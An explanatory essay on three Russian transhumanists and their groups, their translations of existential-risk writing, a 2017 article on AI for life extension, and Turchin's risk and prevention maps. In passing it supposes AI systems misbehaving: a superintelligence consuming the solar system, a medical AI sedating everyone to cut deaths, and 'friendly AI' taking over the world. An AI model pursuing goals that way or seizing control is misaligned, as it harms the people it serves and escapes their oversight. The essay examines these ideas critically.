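# Russian Transhumanists on AI Risk: Danila Medvedev, Mikhail Batin and Alexey Turchin

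## Who are these groups, and how did they join the early study of existential risk?

The Russian Transhumanist Movement ("the Movement") and the Science for Life Extension Foundation ("the Foundation") are two small Moscow groups that campaign for radical life extension. Danila Medvedev helped found the Movement and sits on its coordination council. Mikhail Batin chairs the Foundation. Alexey Turchin, who has worked with both groups, writes about how humanity could die out, and a large part of that work is about AI. In the 2000s, Medvedev and Turchin translated a good deal of the early English-language writing on transhumanism and human extinction into Russian. It is less clear how much Russian work on these subjects reached English-language readers.

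Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. In 2002, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, for example through a collapse with no recovery. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for any risk of disaster on a world scale.

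Friendly AI is an early name for AI whose goals are compatible with human values; researchers now usually say aligned AI. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2002, Bostrom illustrated the worry behind it with an example in which someone tells a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain) to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

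Transhumanists, who hope to live for centuries, were among the first to study extinction. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) explain this by the technologies that interested them. Gene editing might halt ageing, but it might also help someone build an unnaturally dangerous pathogen. Machine intelligence was expected to transform human life but could also end it. As transhumanists examined the benefits of these technologies in the late 1990s, they gradually came to see the harms.

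### The Movement and the Foundation

Sources disagree about when the Movement began. *Transhumanism as the Social Movement* (Cheremnykh and Gubanov, 2024) gives 2003 and traces the Movement to the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Russian Philosophical Society. Turchin also remembers "around 2003". A memorial note in *avturchin's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, lists Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Artyukhov and Igor Kiriluk as organisers. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that promotes defences against global catastrophes, gives 2004 in its profile *Dr. Danila Medvedev*. A critic gives "circa 2005". Probably the Movement grew gradually from a few friends with a website into an organisation, and the sources date its start from different moments.

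The Movement's members wrote a manifesto, quoted by Cheremnykh and Gubanov, that is mainly about immortality. In it they also warn that change is so fast, and the uncontrolled development of "super-technologies" so risky, that either people do nothing and humanity perishes, or they build a splendid future together, for themselves and others. Concern about technological catastrophe was therefore already part of the Movement's public programme, so Turchin did not have to introduce it.

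The Movement's size is uncertain. Cheremnykh and Gubanov give no membership figure for it, but rank it second in participants only to the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), an international body organised by Bostrom and David Pearce in 1998, with more than 6,000 members in about 100 countries. In the same article, they report that another Russian organisation, Russia 2045, had 47,701 people as of February 2024, which would make the Movement third at best.

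The critic who wrote the unsigned wiki article *Russian Transhumanist Movement* gives the low estimate of no more than 100 active participants, mainly in Moscow, and possibly fewer. The critic gives no method and plainly dislikes the leadership. Both estimates could still be roughly right if Cheremnykh and Gubanov are counting everyone who ever signed up and the critic is counting only active participants. The critic's number is probably more useful for judging what the Movement could accomplish.

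The same critic complains that Medvedev and Pride have long run the Movement as the only two active members of its coordination council, without visible elections. According to the critic, Medvedev once described this arrangement as "enlightened authoritarianism". But the critic also credits the Movement with a significant part in making transhumanism known in Russia in the 2000s.

Medvedev began his career as a financial analyst, with a doctorate from a St Petersburg university. According to the Lifeboat Foundation profile, a Russian-language search for "transhumanism" at the time turned up three results, all irrelevant. In 2002 he translated the *Transhumanist FAQ*, the international movement's primer, and posted it online. In 2003 he published the first Russian translation of *The Prospect of Immortality*, Robert Ettinger's book on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death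 in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He headed the Russian chapter of Humanity+ from 2005 to 2010. In March 2007 he and other transhumanists gave a presentation in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, at the invitation of the Liberal Democratic Party.

The profile is promotional. According to it, even Patriarch Kirill of the Russian Orthodox Church now understands what transhumanism is, thanks to Medvedev. Cheremnykh and Gubanov quote Kirill's October 2022 description of the doctrine as "dangerous and unacceptable".

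The Movement's most tangible product is KrioRus, a cryonics company that Medvedev helped found in May 2005 and whose board he chairs. The profile describes it as the first cryonics company outside the United States. By its own count, it was storing 70 people in August 2019, 36 as whole bodies and the rest as heads. Yevgeny Alexandrov, who chairs the Russian Academy of Sciences' commission against pseudoscience, sees no scientific basis for cryonics, and the company admits that nobody yet knows how to revive its clients.

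The Foundation is a charity with a narrower purpose, to support research on the mechanisms of ageing. Batin, a businessman born in 1972, founded it after a period in regional politics. He won a seat in the Kostroma regional parliament in 2004 and led the region's trade union federation from 2005 to 2008. He and the Foundation have helped organise international conferences on the genetics of ageing in Moscow and Sochi, and in 2012 he co-founded a political party devoted to longevity.

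The two groups overlap in personnel. According to his Lifeboat profile, Medvedev was the Foundation's vice-president and chief planning officer from 2008 to 2009. The profile reads as if it came from Medvedev himself, so it is decent evidence that he held the post but weak evidence of what he did in it.

Turchin was also involved in both groups. He was born in Moscow in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, and has been active in the Movement since 2007, according to *Alexei Turchin*, a page by the Mormon Transhumanist Association, an American religious group that heard him speak in 2019. He became the Movement's specialist on global risks. He began working at the Foundation in 2010, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*. He also founded a startup, Digital Immortality Now, which collects data about people so that someone might later bring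 them back to life.

Turchin has four plans for achieving immortality, each a fallback for the one before. Plan A is to defeat ageing, plan B is cryonics, plan C is reconstruction from data, and plan D is survival elsewhere in the multiverse. The Foundation works on plan A and KrioRus on plan B, which partly explains how one person could serve both groups. Turchin and Batin also wrote a book together, *Futurology. XXI Century* (2012), subtitled "Immortality or Global Catastrophe".

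Some of these ideas were Russian in origin. Batin and Turchin both draw on Russian cosmism, an older philosophical tradition, and Turchin draws in particular on Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted humanity to resurrect everyone who had ever died. Cheremnykh and Gubanov date an organised circle of Fedorov's followers from 1993, ten years before the Movement. Russia therefore already had immortalists, but the systematic study of extinction seems to have come from abroad.

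### Translations and a preface

Contact with Bostrom's ideas began in 2003, when Medvedev disputed the simulation argument Bostrom had published that year. The argument leaves three possibilities: humanity dies out relatively soon, it gains the power to simulate whole universes but chooses not to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation now. In his essay *Are We Living In Nick Bostrom's Speculation?*, Medvedev claimed to find serious mathematical and logical errors in the argument.

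Turchin joined the field as a translator. The best source on this is his post of 10 September 2008 on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog (2008). He wrote that language and cultural isolation kept Russian and Western research unknown to each other's audiences. He had spent a lot of time translating Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas and others into Russian, along with most of the Lifeboat Foundation's site. He had also set up an online library on global catastrophic risks and human extinction, with texts in Russian and English.

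Other pages support this. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page for Turchin lists the titles, including Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, a companion piece on the systematic errors people make in judging such risks, and a primer on the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of all humans that extinction may be nearer than we think. A Russian academic website hosts Bostrom's *Угрозы существованию человечества. Анализ сценариев вымирания* ("Threats to the Existence of Humanity: An Analysis of Extinction Scenarios") and credits Turchin as the translator.

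These texts were well chosen. Beard and Torres date the field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, so by about 2008 a Russian reader with Turchin's library had both the founding document and one of the main early statements of the AI problem in their own language. Without download figures, it is unclear how many people read them.

The 2008 post also announces Turchin's own book, *The Structure of the Global Catastrophe*. Turchin wanted to work out how different disasters could interact over time, since all of them might happen in the 21st century. The Movement sponsored the book, and Bostrom wrote a short preface. A publisher had already brought out a shorter version, retitled *War and 25 Other Scenarios of the End of the World*. Turchin had called it *Gnoseology of Catastrophes* (gnoseology is the theory of knowledge) because his main idea was that our inability to predict the future amounts to the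 end of the world.

The publications list of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded in 2005, supports Turchin's statement that Bostrom wrote the preface. It lists the preface as Bostrom's *Parenthetical word* (2008). The title looks like a mistranslation, because the Russian phrase for "introductory word" is also the grammatical term for a parenthetical word. The entry puts the preface on a single page, 22, and names "V. Prajd", evidently Valeria Pride of the Movement, beside the book. The list also includes the book itself, Turchin's *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008).

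Bostrom's one-page introduction shows that a leading figure in the field knew of the project and was willing to put his name to it, but it doesn't show that he took any ideas from it. Few of his Western colleagues could have used the book in 2008, because it was in Russian. Turchin had run it through translation software and was correcting the output by hand. He had reached page 27 of 390 and was asking for a native speaker to help.

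### What went out of Russia

Turchin also tried to bring Russian ideas to the rest of the world. Most of the first item in the 2008 post is about three Russian researchers whose work he thought people elsewhere should check, though he added that he could not prove they were right.

A. V. Karnaukhov's theory of "greenhouse catastrophe" held that water vapour, methane from the Arctic seabed and delayed ocean warming would reinforce one another, raising temperatures by several tens of degrees by the end of the century and killing off humanity. (A man of the same name, apparently the same person, wrote a 1999 programme called "Life Forever" for repeatedly restoring people's youth.) Drobyshevsky thought that Jupiter's moon Callisto might soon explode through a reaction of hydrogen and oxygen in its ice, showering Earth with comets, and he wanted a space mission sent there. Turchin wrote to him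 that if the theory was right, a mission that drilled into the crust might set off the explosion. Aranovich, who reviewed Turchin's book, told Turchin that his own group had designed a ten-ton probe that could melt its way 1,000 km into the Earth in a month. Turchin saw a danger of supervolcanoes and asked whether anyone had done a safety analysis, but nobody had.

Turchin asked the right question about each of these items, which was whether the research or the remedy could itself cause the disaster. The items are strange, though, and a Western reader in 2008 might well have stopped reading there.

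He also had an argument of his own to offer readers abroad, in an article called "Is SETI Dangerous?". SETI is the search for radio signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. The argument depends on the possibility of "seed AI", an AI that can improve itself. A civilisation with such an AI could broadcast its code. The signal would begin with video, which is easy to recognise because lines and frames end at regular intervals. In the video, the senders would explain their language and promise great benefits to anyone who ran the program. Naive young civilisations would run it, and the code would eliminate them.

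Personal contacts followed in 2014, when Turchin spoke at a conference on global catastrophic risk in California, moderated part of it and helped to produce it. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies counts five speakers on the Russian side in its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk conference*. The other speakers included a "Baum", evidently Seth Baum, who had founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011.

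Ideas were still mostly coming into Moscow rather than going out. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, had a local group there, and *Moscow* (2015), the notice for its meetup of 14 June 2015, gives the venue as the offices of the internet company Yandex. Members had asked for fewer lectures, so there was only one, by Turchin, on a roadmap of possible AI scenarios, both friendly and unfriendly. He also spoke at the rationalist club Kocherga on the global risks of AI in the ten years before superintelligence. The programme, *Mini-conference "Near-term AI safety"*, gives the date as Saturday 14 October without a year, which fits 2017. Kiriluk, one of the Movement's four organisers and a translator of Pearce, had organised Moscow's first effective altruism meetup in about 2013. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, later supplied much of the money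 for research on existential risk.

Publication in English came next. Turchin's article *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), which accompanies one of his maps, lists the Foundation and Digital Immortality Now as his affiliations. His most frequent co-author has been David Denkenberger, an American engineer who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Together they published a classification of AI disasters in 2018 and *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* in 2021, which sets out a colour code for the size of a danger, modelled on the Torino scale for asteroids. Co-authorship is better evidence of influence than a preface, because both authors endorse the argument.

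In the first issue of a newsletter on Russian risks, Turchin (2019) argued that high technology, poor management, a high tolerance of risk and the effort to catch up militarily with China and the West make Russia prone to technological catastrophe. He wrote that most work on prevention goes on in the West, especially in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and that even the best policies there may not help if the disaster starts elsewhere. In 2008, shortly after the war in Georgia, he had similarly feared that a weakening Russia facing American missile defences might be tempted to build a doomsday machine.

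The activities of the three men and their groups in 2025 and 2026 are uncertain. Medvedev's undated Lifeboat profile lists three projects: NeyroKod, a platform for managing complex projects over 30 to 50 years; a set of tools for augmenting intelligence; and virtual-reality software for designing molecular machines. Batin was still defending cryonics on social media in May 2024. In an undated LessWrong note, Turchin warned people who use AI for diagnosis about "medical parasitic AI".

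### The Russians in the history of the field

Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves. The first, in the 2000s, was openly transhumanist. Its members wanted a technological utopia, cared about anything that might prevent it, and sorted dangers by cause, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. Effective altruists shaped the second. Researchers in the third wave pay more attention to how whole systems fail, and many of them don't share the transhumanist hopes.

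On this scheme, the Movement belongs in the first wave by both date and outlook. Yet Beard and Torres don't mention the Movement, the Foundation, Medvedev, Batin, or any of the three researchers Turchin presented in 2008. They mention Turchin only once, in the acknowledgements, where they thank him for comments.

The omission is understandable. Beard and Torres say that the field has been overwhelmingly English-speaking and clustered around wealthy universities in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia, and a history of that cluster will tend to miss a Moscow group that worked in Russian outside any university. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the chapter mentions Ćirković, whom Turchin translated, several times. Ćirković published in English early, and he edited the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom in 2008, when Turchin was looking for someone to correct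 his English.

Beard and Torres trace the third wave's interest in how disasters interact to a 2014 paper on planetary boundaries by Baum and Itsuki Handoh, and to people arriving from disaster studies and the earth sciences. Turchin's book was about such interactions ten years before the third wave took them up, but this doesn't show that he influenced it, since two groups can easily notice independently that catastrophes affect one another.

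There is strong evidence that the Movement brought ideas into Russia. It includes named translations, one of them on a Russian academic site and bearing Turchin's name, and the testimony of a critic. The evidence of influence abroad is much weaker, and nearly all of it concerns Turchin alone: a one-page preface, a conference he helped run, a line of thanks, and his papers with Denkenberger. Only the papers gave other researchers an argument in a form they could readily use.

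## What do Medvedev and Batin say about AI?

Batin co-wrote a 2017 journal article on AI and a 2012 book on the future of humanity, both with Turchin. In an interview from about 2021, Medvedev talked about technology in general and hardly singled out AI. All of this predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what either man thinks of the AI of 2026.

In the book *Futurology. XXI Century*, Batin and Turchin present the future as a choice between physical immortality and global catastrophe, which humanity may make within this century. They believe rapid technological advance forces this choice. They hold each person responsible for which future arrives and offer practical steps towards extending life and preventing catastrophe.

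Superintelligence, unlike a drug that slows ageing, complicates the choice of "immortality or global catastrophe". The phrase suggests that anything that brings one closer makes the other less likely, but superintelligence might bring about either, and building it sooner may make catastrophe more likely.

### AI as a cure for ageing

*Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017) describes the road to immortality in much more detail. Batin and Turchin wrote it with Denkenberger, Sergey Markov and Alisa Zhila, who worked at IBM. It is unclear which sentences are Batin's own, but he is the first author and presumably agreed with the general argument.

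Some transhumanists think the best way to defeat death is to fund research on ageing now. Others would rather build a friendly superintelligence and let it solve the problem. The article tries to combine the two approaches, using what the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey named "longevity escape velocity". If medicine adds more than a year to average life expectancy every year, anyone who lives to that point can live indefinitely, barring accidents and global catastrophes. A person therefore needs to survive only until medicine is improving that fast, not until superintelligence arrives.

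How hard this is depends on when human-level AI comes. If it comes within two decades of 2017, Batin and colleagues expect most people alive in 2017 to benefit. If it comes only towards the end of the century, they expect most of those people to die first unless they make a huge effort to use every treatment available in the meantime. The forecasts they cite vary widely. In one poll, AI researchers expected AI to master human language around 2026, which turned out about right, and gave even odds that machines would beat humans at every task by 2062.

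The first stage is narrow AI, AI that is strong in one domain but lacks general human-level ability. They think its most useful application is finding combinations of geroprotectors, drugs that slow ageing. They treat this as a search for the lowest point of a function of ten or more variables, a kind of problem that machine learning handles well. A second application is finding biomarkers, measurements that show how far a body has aged, so that researchers can judge a treatment without waiting for people to die. The company Gero, for instance, trained a neural network on movement records from wearable devices and derived a measure of ageing from it.

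To show how much is at stake, the authors take the yearly risk of death of a ten-year-old American girl, 0.000084, and calculate how long people would live if that risk never rose. They get 5,925 years, compared with 81 with ageing. A constant risk of that size gives an average of about 11,900 years, so they seem to have halved the figure by mistake. Either figure supports their point that nearly all deaths in rich countries come from the rise in risk with age.

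At the second stage, human-level AI would act as a personal doctor that adjusts each patient's drugs daily. It would also work as an "artificial scientist", forming hypotheses and running experiments, while robots in people's homes collected data for clinical trials. The authors expect this stage to be short because they assume that a human-level AI can improve itself.

With superintelligence, a single self-replicating nanorobot injected into the body would multiply and replace living cells within hours or weeks, perhaps sparing the neurons responsible for personal experience. Computers would take over people's minds and keep backup copies. A superintelligence might also simulate the past in enough detail to reconstruct everyone who ever lived, which is Fedorov's programme of universal resurrection carried out by machine.

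The authors are more sceptical about the near future than about the distant one. They point out that a rule-based program was already diagnosing better than doctors in 1979, but no revolution in healthcare followed. Most medical AI startups disappear within a few years, and hospitals might take decades to adopt what laboratories invent. But the authors also compare the growth of AI, which they say doubles every year, with the risk of death, which doubles about every seven years of age. They suggest that AI's growth could make up for the rising risk, though they concede that AI progress may level off. The comparison is weak because the two rates have no common unit, and doubling speech recognition scores doesn't halve anyone's chance of dying.

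### Is a medical AI safer?

Batin and colleagues discuss danger in one short passage of the article. They say AI safety is beyond their scope, then make two mostly reassuring points about it.

One is that medical AI exists to preserve lives, while military AI is generally for destroying them. If an AI keeps its creators' values, then one that grew out of medicine should be less harmful. The authors know that this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. They say only that medical AI may be safer if the thesis has exceptions.

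This argument depends largely on the AI keeping its creators' values, and people who worry about friendly AI are unsure that it will. In Bostrom's example of the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, the person who set the problem had no wish to destroy anything. A medical goal can go wrong in the same way. An AI ordered to minimize the death rate could keep everyone sedated in a padded room. Although starting from medicine doesn't ensure that an AI's goals will be good, it is probably still better than starting from weapons, if only because a medical AI need not control missiles.

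They also describe what they call the Upgrade Net. It would begin with patient organisations that work as social networks, where people who want to fight ageing share data and fund trials. Later, implants would connect the members' brains directly, with an AI "firewall" to control what each person shares. Eventually the members would merge with the AI. Medvedev and Batin expect the resulting superintelligence to have human values because it would consist of people. They add that AI based on copies of human minds may be less prone to improve itself explosively, because such minds are complex and opaque. The network could then act as a global police force, looking for terrorists and preventing other dangerous AI from appearing.

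This at least offers a mechanism, unlike the argument from medicine. But human values include a desire for power, and a network able to stop every rival AI on Earth would have a great deal of power. Opacity is also an odd reason for reassurance, because although it might slow a mind's attempts to redesign itself, it would equally hamper anyone trying to check what that mind was doing.

The authors give one sentence to the possibility that medical AI could increase the risk. They write that work on brain implants could lead to AI modelled on the brain, which Bostrom considers dangerous, and that medical AI might be less controlled than military AI and so run away. They don't say how likely this is. Their introduction predicts that medical AI will "at least partly offset" the existential risk from AI, but that prediction requires some comparison of how much medical AI would reduce and increase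 the risk.

### Medvedev's fear of going slowly

Medvedev's best-known worry is instead that we will develop too slowly. "If we develop slowly, everything will die, collapse," he told Realnoe Vremya in *Futurologist Medvedev about cryonics, immortality and pandemic*.

Medvedev's reasoning starts from two pictures of the future. In the transhumanist one, people become immortal and build artificial intelligence and nanorobots. In the other, which goes back to the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, natural resources run out and civilisation collapses. Medvedev called the transhumanist picture "sheer mythology", which is surprising from a founder of the Movement, though the English translation is rough. He didn't reject it altogether, and said that his task was to combine the two and ask what happens when AI and nanorobots arrive in a world that is running out of resources. In that situation,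 he thought, only radical technologies give humanity any alternative to collapse.

He named nanotechnology and "atomic production", apparently building things atom by atom, as the way out, but he didn't name AI. So the interview is good evidence that he fears stagnation, but it gives no evidence that he wants superintelligence built quickly. It also doesn't show that he thinks AI is harmless. He listed an asteroid, an explosion on the Sun and a pandemic as disasters that could strike at any moment, but the absence of AI from the list means little because he was answering a question about the coronavirus.

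He was also disappointed. He said transhumanists at the turn of the century had wrongly thought that technological trends were unstoppable. As an example, Medvedev said the developers of an American artificial heart got permission in 2000 to test it on only ten calves, and discovered many of its faults only when they moved on to twelve human patients. He blamed society's ethical scruples about animals. The story makes a poor case for haste, though, because the developers had tested too little before using the device on people. It could equally be used to argue for more testing of AI before its release.

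Medvedev's other relevant interest is in making people smarter. OpenExO's speaker page *Danila Medvedev* lists four aims, one of which is to develop tools for "individual and collective intelligence augmentation". Another is to make immortality available to everyone through head transplants, life support and cryonics. He may well prefer smarter humans to smarter machines, but the listed aims don't compare the two. Longevity was still his public subject on 4 November 2024, when Pitalev photographed him at a Moscow session on how longer lives will change society (*Inventing the Future symposium*, 2024).

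### The price of waiting

People who expect to die of ageing have a reason to want superintelligence soon. Often they also fear human extinction, which gives them a reason to wait, so they have to weigh the two fears against each other.

The case for speed is based on how many people would die during a delay. Batin and colleagues write that each day's delay in reaching a superintelligence able to reverse ageing means 100,000 more deaths, or about 36.5 million a year. These are real people, most of whom presumably want to go on living. If a delay brings no extra safety, because researchers waste it or less careful developers carry on regardless, they die for nothing. Medvedev's fear that a world without radical technology is heading for collapse strengthens the case, because if he is right, waiting also risks catastrophe.

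The authors credit the number to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which is awkward to cite in favor of speed. Bostrom argued there that delay loses an enormous amount of value, but he concluded that someone who wants the most good overall should care about safety more than speed, because the future could contain so many people that even slightly reducing the risk of losing it outweighs a very long delay.

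Suppose, however, that only people now alive count, and that one of them has a chance *p* of dying within the year. Building superintelligence now carries an extinction risk *r*, and building it a year later carries a lower risk *s*. If superintelligence cures ageing at once whenever it doesn't kill everyone, waiting gives this person the better chance of survival when (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) is greater than 1 − *r*. When these risks are small, a year's wait is worth it if it lowers the extinction risk by more than the person's chance of dying that year.

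The answer therefore depends heavily on age. For the ten-year-old girl in the article, a reduction of about one in 12,000 is enough. A person in their eighties, with perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of dying within the year, would need a reduction of about five percentage points. Unsurprisingly, people who think a lot about their own ageing tend to be impatient.

For the whole population, the rule gives a figure in between, a little under half a percentage point per year of delay. The illustration below uses invented risks, a population of eight billion and the article's 100,000 deaths a day, and leaves out everyone born during the delay.

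| Choice | Deaths from ageing during the wait | Expected deaths from extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, 10% risk | 0 | 800 million | 800 million |
| Wait ten years, risk falls to 5% | 365 million | 382 million | 747 million |
| Wait ten years, risk falls to 6% | 365 million | 458 million | 823 million |

A change of one percentage point reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate the effect of ten years of safety research that precisely. A calculation that counts only people alive today therefore doesn't settle much, though it does show that neither position is foolish.

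The case for waiting is stronger than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the table gives no weight to future generations, and most people give them some. Second, the transhumanists believe that people who die during the delay might be revived, either through cryonics or by a later superintelligence that reconstructs them from their data. Extinction would leave nobody to revive them. Someone who expects plan B or plan C to succeed should therefore be more willing to wait than other people.

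Narrow AI also reduces the harm of delaying superintelligence. Every treatment that lowers the yearly chance of dying means fewer deaths during another year of safety research, and if people could reach longevity escape velocity with narrow AI alone, there would be little medical reason to hurry to superintelligence. Batin and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that nobody needs to wait for superintelligence to gain an indefinite life. But they use the point to advise readers on staying alive until better AI arrives (join a patient organisation, sign up for cryonics, collect your data), and they don't discuss whether developers should slow down in the meantime. It is doubtful how much extra time for safety research narrow AI could provide, since they themselves allow decades for medicine to adopt it.

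## How do Turchin's maps of catastrophe and prevention work?

Turchin's maps are one-page charts that sort every risk, or every remedy, he could find. Between June and October 2015 he posted at least nine of them on LessWrong, on subjects ranging from life extension to the kind of simulation we might be living in. Two are about extinction in general. One is a typology of the ways humanity could die out, and the other is a plan of the ways to prevent it. (A map of AI failures from the same summer covers similar ground to his later paper with Denkenberger.)

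Turchin collects every known item, sorts the items on two axes and looks for gaps. He compared the typology to the periodic table and hoped it would help to predict new risks, but it works better as a checklist. Mendeleev could predict missing elements because chemical properties recur in a regular pattern as atomic weight rises. No such pattern links the ways humanity might die out to the periods in which that might happen, so an empty cell could mean either that nobody has thought of the danger or that there isn't one.

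### The typology of extinction risks

The typology began with Aranovich, the geologist who told Turchin about a probe that could melt its way deep into the Earth. Turchin was most surprised by how easily he had learned of it. If a family friend outside the field knew of a possible way to destroy humanity, without fully recognising it as one, specialists in other subjects might know of many more. He started a list and soon had about 100 items, though he didn't think all of them were dangerous.

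One axis of the map shows the basic mechanism of the risk, and the other shows the historical epoch in which it could happen. Turchin also graded each risk as main, possible or hypothetical. He based the epochs on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's model of the future, in which technology grows exponentially and produces "super technologies" by the middle of the 21st century. Someone who expects slower progress would have to move many items to later columns.

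Readers on LessWrong raised two good objections. The first was that the map mixed human extinction with the collapse of civilisation and with things that are merely bad. The reader who raised it argued that resource depletion can't kill everyone and that fascism isn't an extinction risk at all, and also noticed that voluntary extinction was missing. Turchin replied that he meant to show only extinction risks, but that collapse and dangerous ideologies make extinction more likely. He promised to move such items to a separate line of "second level risks".

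Another reader asked where the probabilities in the columns for 2030 and 2050 came from. Turchin answered that the figures were "more or less arbitrary". Extinction would happen only once and leave no observers, so he thought a probability could only express how much weight to give one scenario against another. He wanted the numbers to show that the risks were high and growing, and to add up to about 50%, in line with other authors' estimates. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave 50% over 100 years, and the philosopher John Leslie, whose estimate he remembered as 30% over 200 years, but Leslie had given 30% over 500 years.

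These two estimates are far apart. Leslie's comes to only about 7% a century if the risk is constant. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2024) write that Rees's 50% is a broader estimate, which covers collapse as well as extinction. Turchin therefore seems to have fitted the total for an extinction map to a figure that includes collapse, which is the confusion the first reader complained about.

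Turchin offered no prizes for improving this map, because he didn't want people to be too creative about new ways to die. He asked anyone with a dangerous idea to send it privately, or just to mention that it existed.

### The prevention map

The map of remedies lists plans from top to bottom, each a fallback for the one above, and shows time from left to right. It assumes that strong AI arrives around 2050. In 2015, Turchin estimated each plan's chance of preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe if nobody carried out any other plan.

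| Plan | What it involves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A1.1 | Central control by an international body | 10% |
| A1.2 | Decentralised monitoring of risks | 10% |
| A2 | Friendly AI | 10% |
| A3 | A more resilient civilisation | 1% |
| A4 | Space colonisation | 1% |
| B | Shelters and bunkers to survive the catastrophe | 1% |
| C | Traces of information for a future civilisation | 0.001% |
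| D | Improbable ideas | 0.001% |

Turchin ranked central control first because it needs no fundamentally new technology or social invention. But people are bad at uniting, and an attempt to unite them by force could start a world war. Friendly AI may be impossible, and it can't prevent a nuclear war that happens before anyone builds it. Space colonies would protect some people from an asteroid but not from a hostile AI, which could reach them over communication links.

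Turchin put "bad plans", which would make catastrophe more likely, below the other plans. They include reducing the population, causing small disasters to halt progress, and Luddism. A later version of the map lists stranger ideas alongside Plan D, including asking extraterrestrials for help and living an interesting life so that whoever runs our simulation doesn't switch it off.

Each plan has five steps. The first is to work out a theory of the risks, and the second is to raise money, win support and build infrastructure. The third uses existing tools such as bans and video surveillance. The fourth relies on future technology, such as a worldwide shield against nanorobots, which could end most risks but might itself go wrong. The fifth is "indestructibility", Turchin's term for a state in which the chance of a global catastrophe is almost zero. He admits that the steps suit central control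 best.

To fill the gaps in his map, Turchin (2015), in *Roadmap*, offered $50 for any new way of preventing extinction, up to a total of $500. An idea had to be rational, consistent with modern science and absent from the map. He judged the entries himself and was generous. One reader won a prize for suggesting the word "resilient" in place of "robust". Another won two, for making conflict less common and for better translation, but then had doubts about a world with a single language and asked him to take one back. Turchin paid the prizes with money he had earned selling art, and he soon spent twice his budget. He wanted to add every good idea to the map, but paying for them himself gave him a reason to refuse them.

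The contest improved the map. Of about 100 ideas, 21 came from the public, and most of those went into the block on decentralised monitoring. That block grew out of the discussion, in which Turchin asked whether a system for controlling risks could work without a central power, as bitcoin works without a central bank. He immediately saw that local police and health authorities could watch their own neighbourhoods but could do little about a rogue state building a doomsday weapon.

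It also exposed a weakness in the method. Turchin wanted the list to counter availability bias, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. One reader had skipped the map, looked up global catastrophic risk on Wikipedia and tried to think of solutions from scratch. Several of the reader's first ideas were missing from the map. The reader suspected that people who studied the map first were mostly proposing ideas close to those already on it. If so, a map could lead its users to overlook the same things its author did.

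### Adding up the plans

Turchin put the risk of a global catastrophe before the end of the century at 50% without a plan, and hoped that the most effective plan would cut it tenfold, to about 5%. But if the plans succeed or fail independently, his own estimates of their chances imply that the risk would fall only to about 35%. The six plans with at least a 1% chance of success would all fail about 71% of the time (0.9³ × 0.99³), and Plans C and D are too unlikely to change the result. To bring the risk down to 5%, each of the three leading plans would need about a 53% chance of success.

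The plans are probably not independent, though, because some would fail for the same reason. Governments that can't agree on an international authority will also find it hard to hold back an AI race long enough to make AI friendly. In the extreme case, where the weaker plans work only when the strongest ones do, the total chance of success is just 10% and the risk falls to 45%.

Plans can also conflict. A world authority, a friendly AI and a decentralised network can't all have ultimate control of the planet, and Turchin considers the struggle for that control a major global risk in itself.

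On the other hand, some plans would help others. International control might keep the world safe until friendly AI was ready, and a more resilient civilisation would have longer to try the other plans. This could matter a lot, because Turchin's estimates assume that each plan works alone. Without such help, the plans would have a combined chance of success of 33% at best, if no two ever succeeded in the same circumstances, and the risk would still be about 34%.

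### Later versions

Turchin (2017) regrouped the plans in *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*. Plan A1 became "peaceful integration", covering both central control and decentralised monitoring. Resilience and space colonies moved to Plan B, where they fit better because they mostly help people survive a disaster. Friendly AI joined Plan A2, "world takeover", beside unification through war or a super-weapon. A new Plan A3 held solutions that need no global control, such as quarantines. It also included creating AI soon to get through the dangerous period quickly, an entry Turchin marked "bad plan?".

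In the 2018 article that accompanies the map, Turchin explained why he put friendly AI under "takeover". He argued that to take over the world, an AI would have to be a military AI at some stage, and it would have to work at the first attempt, which he thought very unlikely. A year earlier, he and Batin had suggested in their article that AI with medical origins might be safer. If even a friendly AI needs a military stage before it can protect the world, its medical origins would be less reassuring.

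The article also compares plans in a better way. Besides a plan's chance of success, Turchin now considered which other plans it would rule out (a ban on technology, for instance, would prevent space colonies) and the risk that it would itself cause a catastrophe. By this standard, a modest plan can rank above an ambitious one. Using nuclear submarines as refuges would save people in only a few scenarios but add no new danger, whereas a world government could become a reckless dictatorship.

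Turchin's estimates also seem to have fallen. He gave "some version of Plan A" a 10% chance of success, Plan B 1% and Plan C less than 0.01%. If the first figure covers the whole of Plan A, the plans have a combined chance of about 11%, which would reduce a 50% risk only to about 45%.

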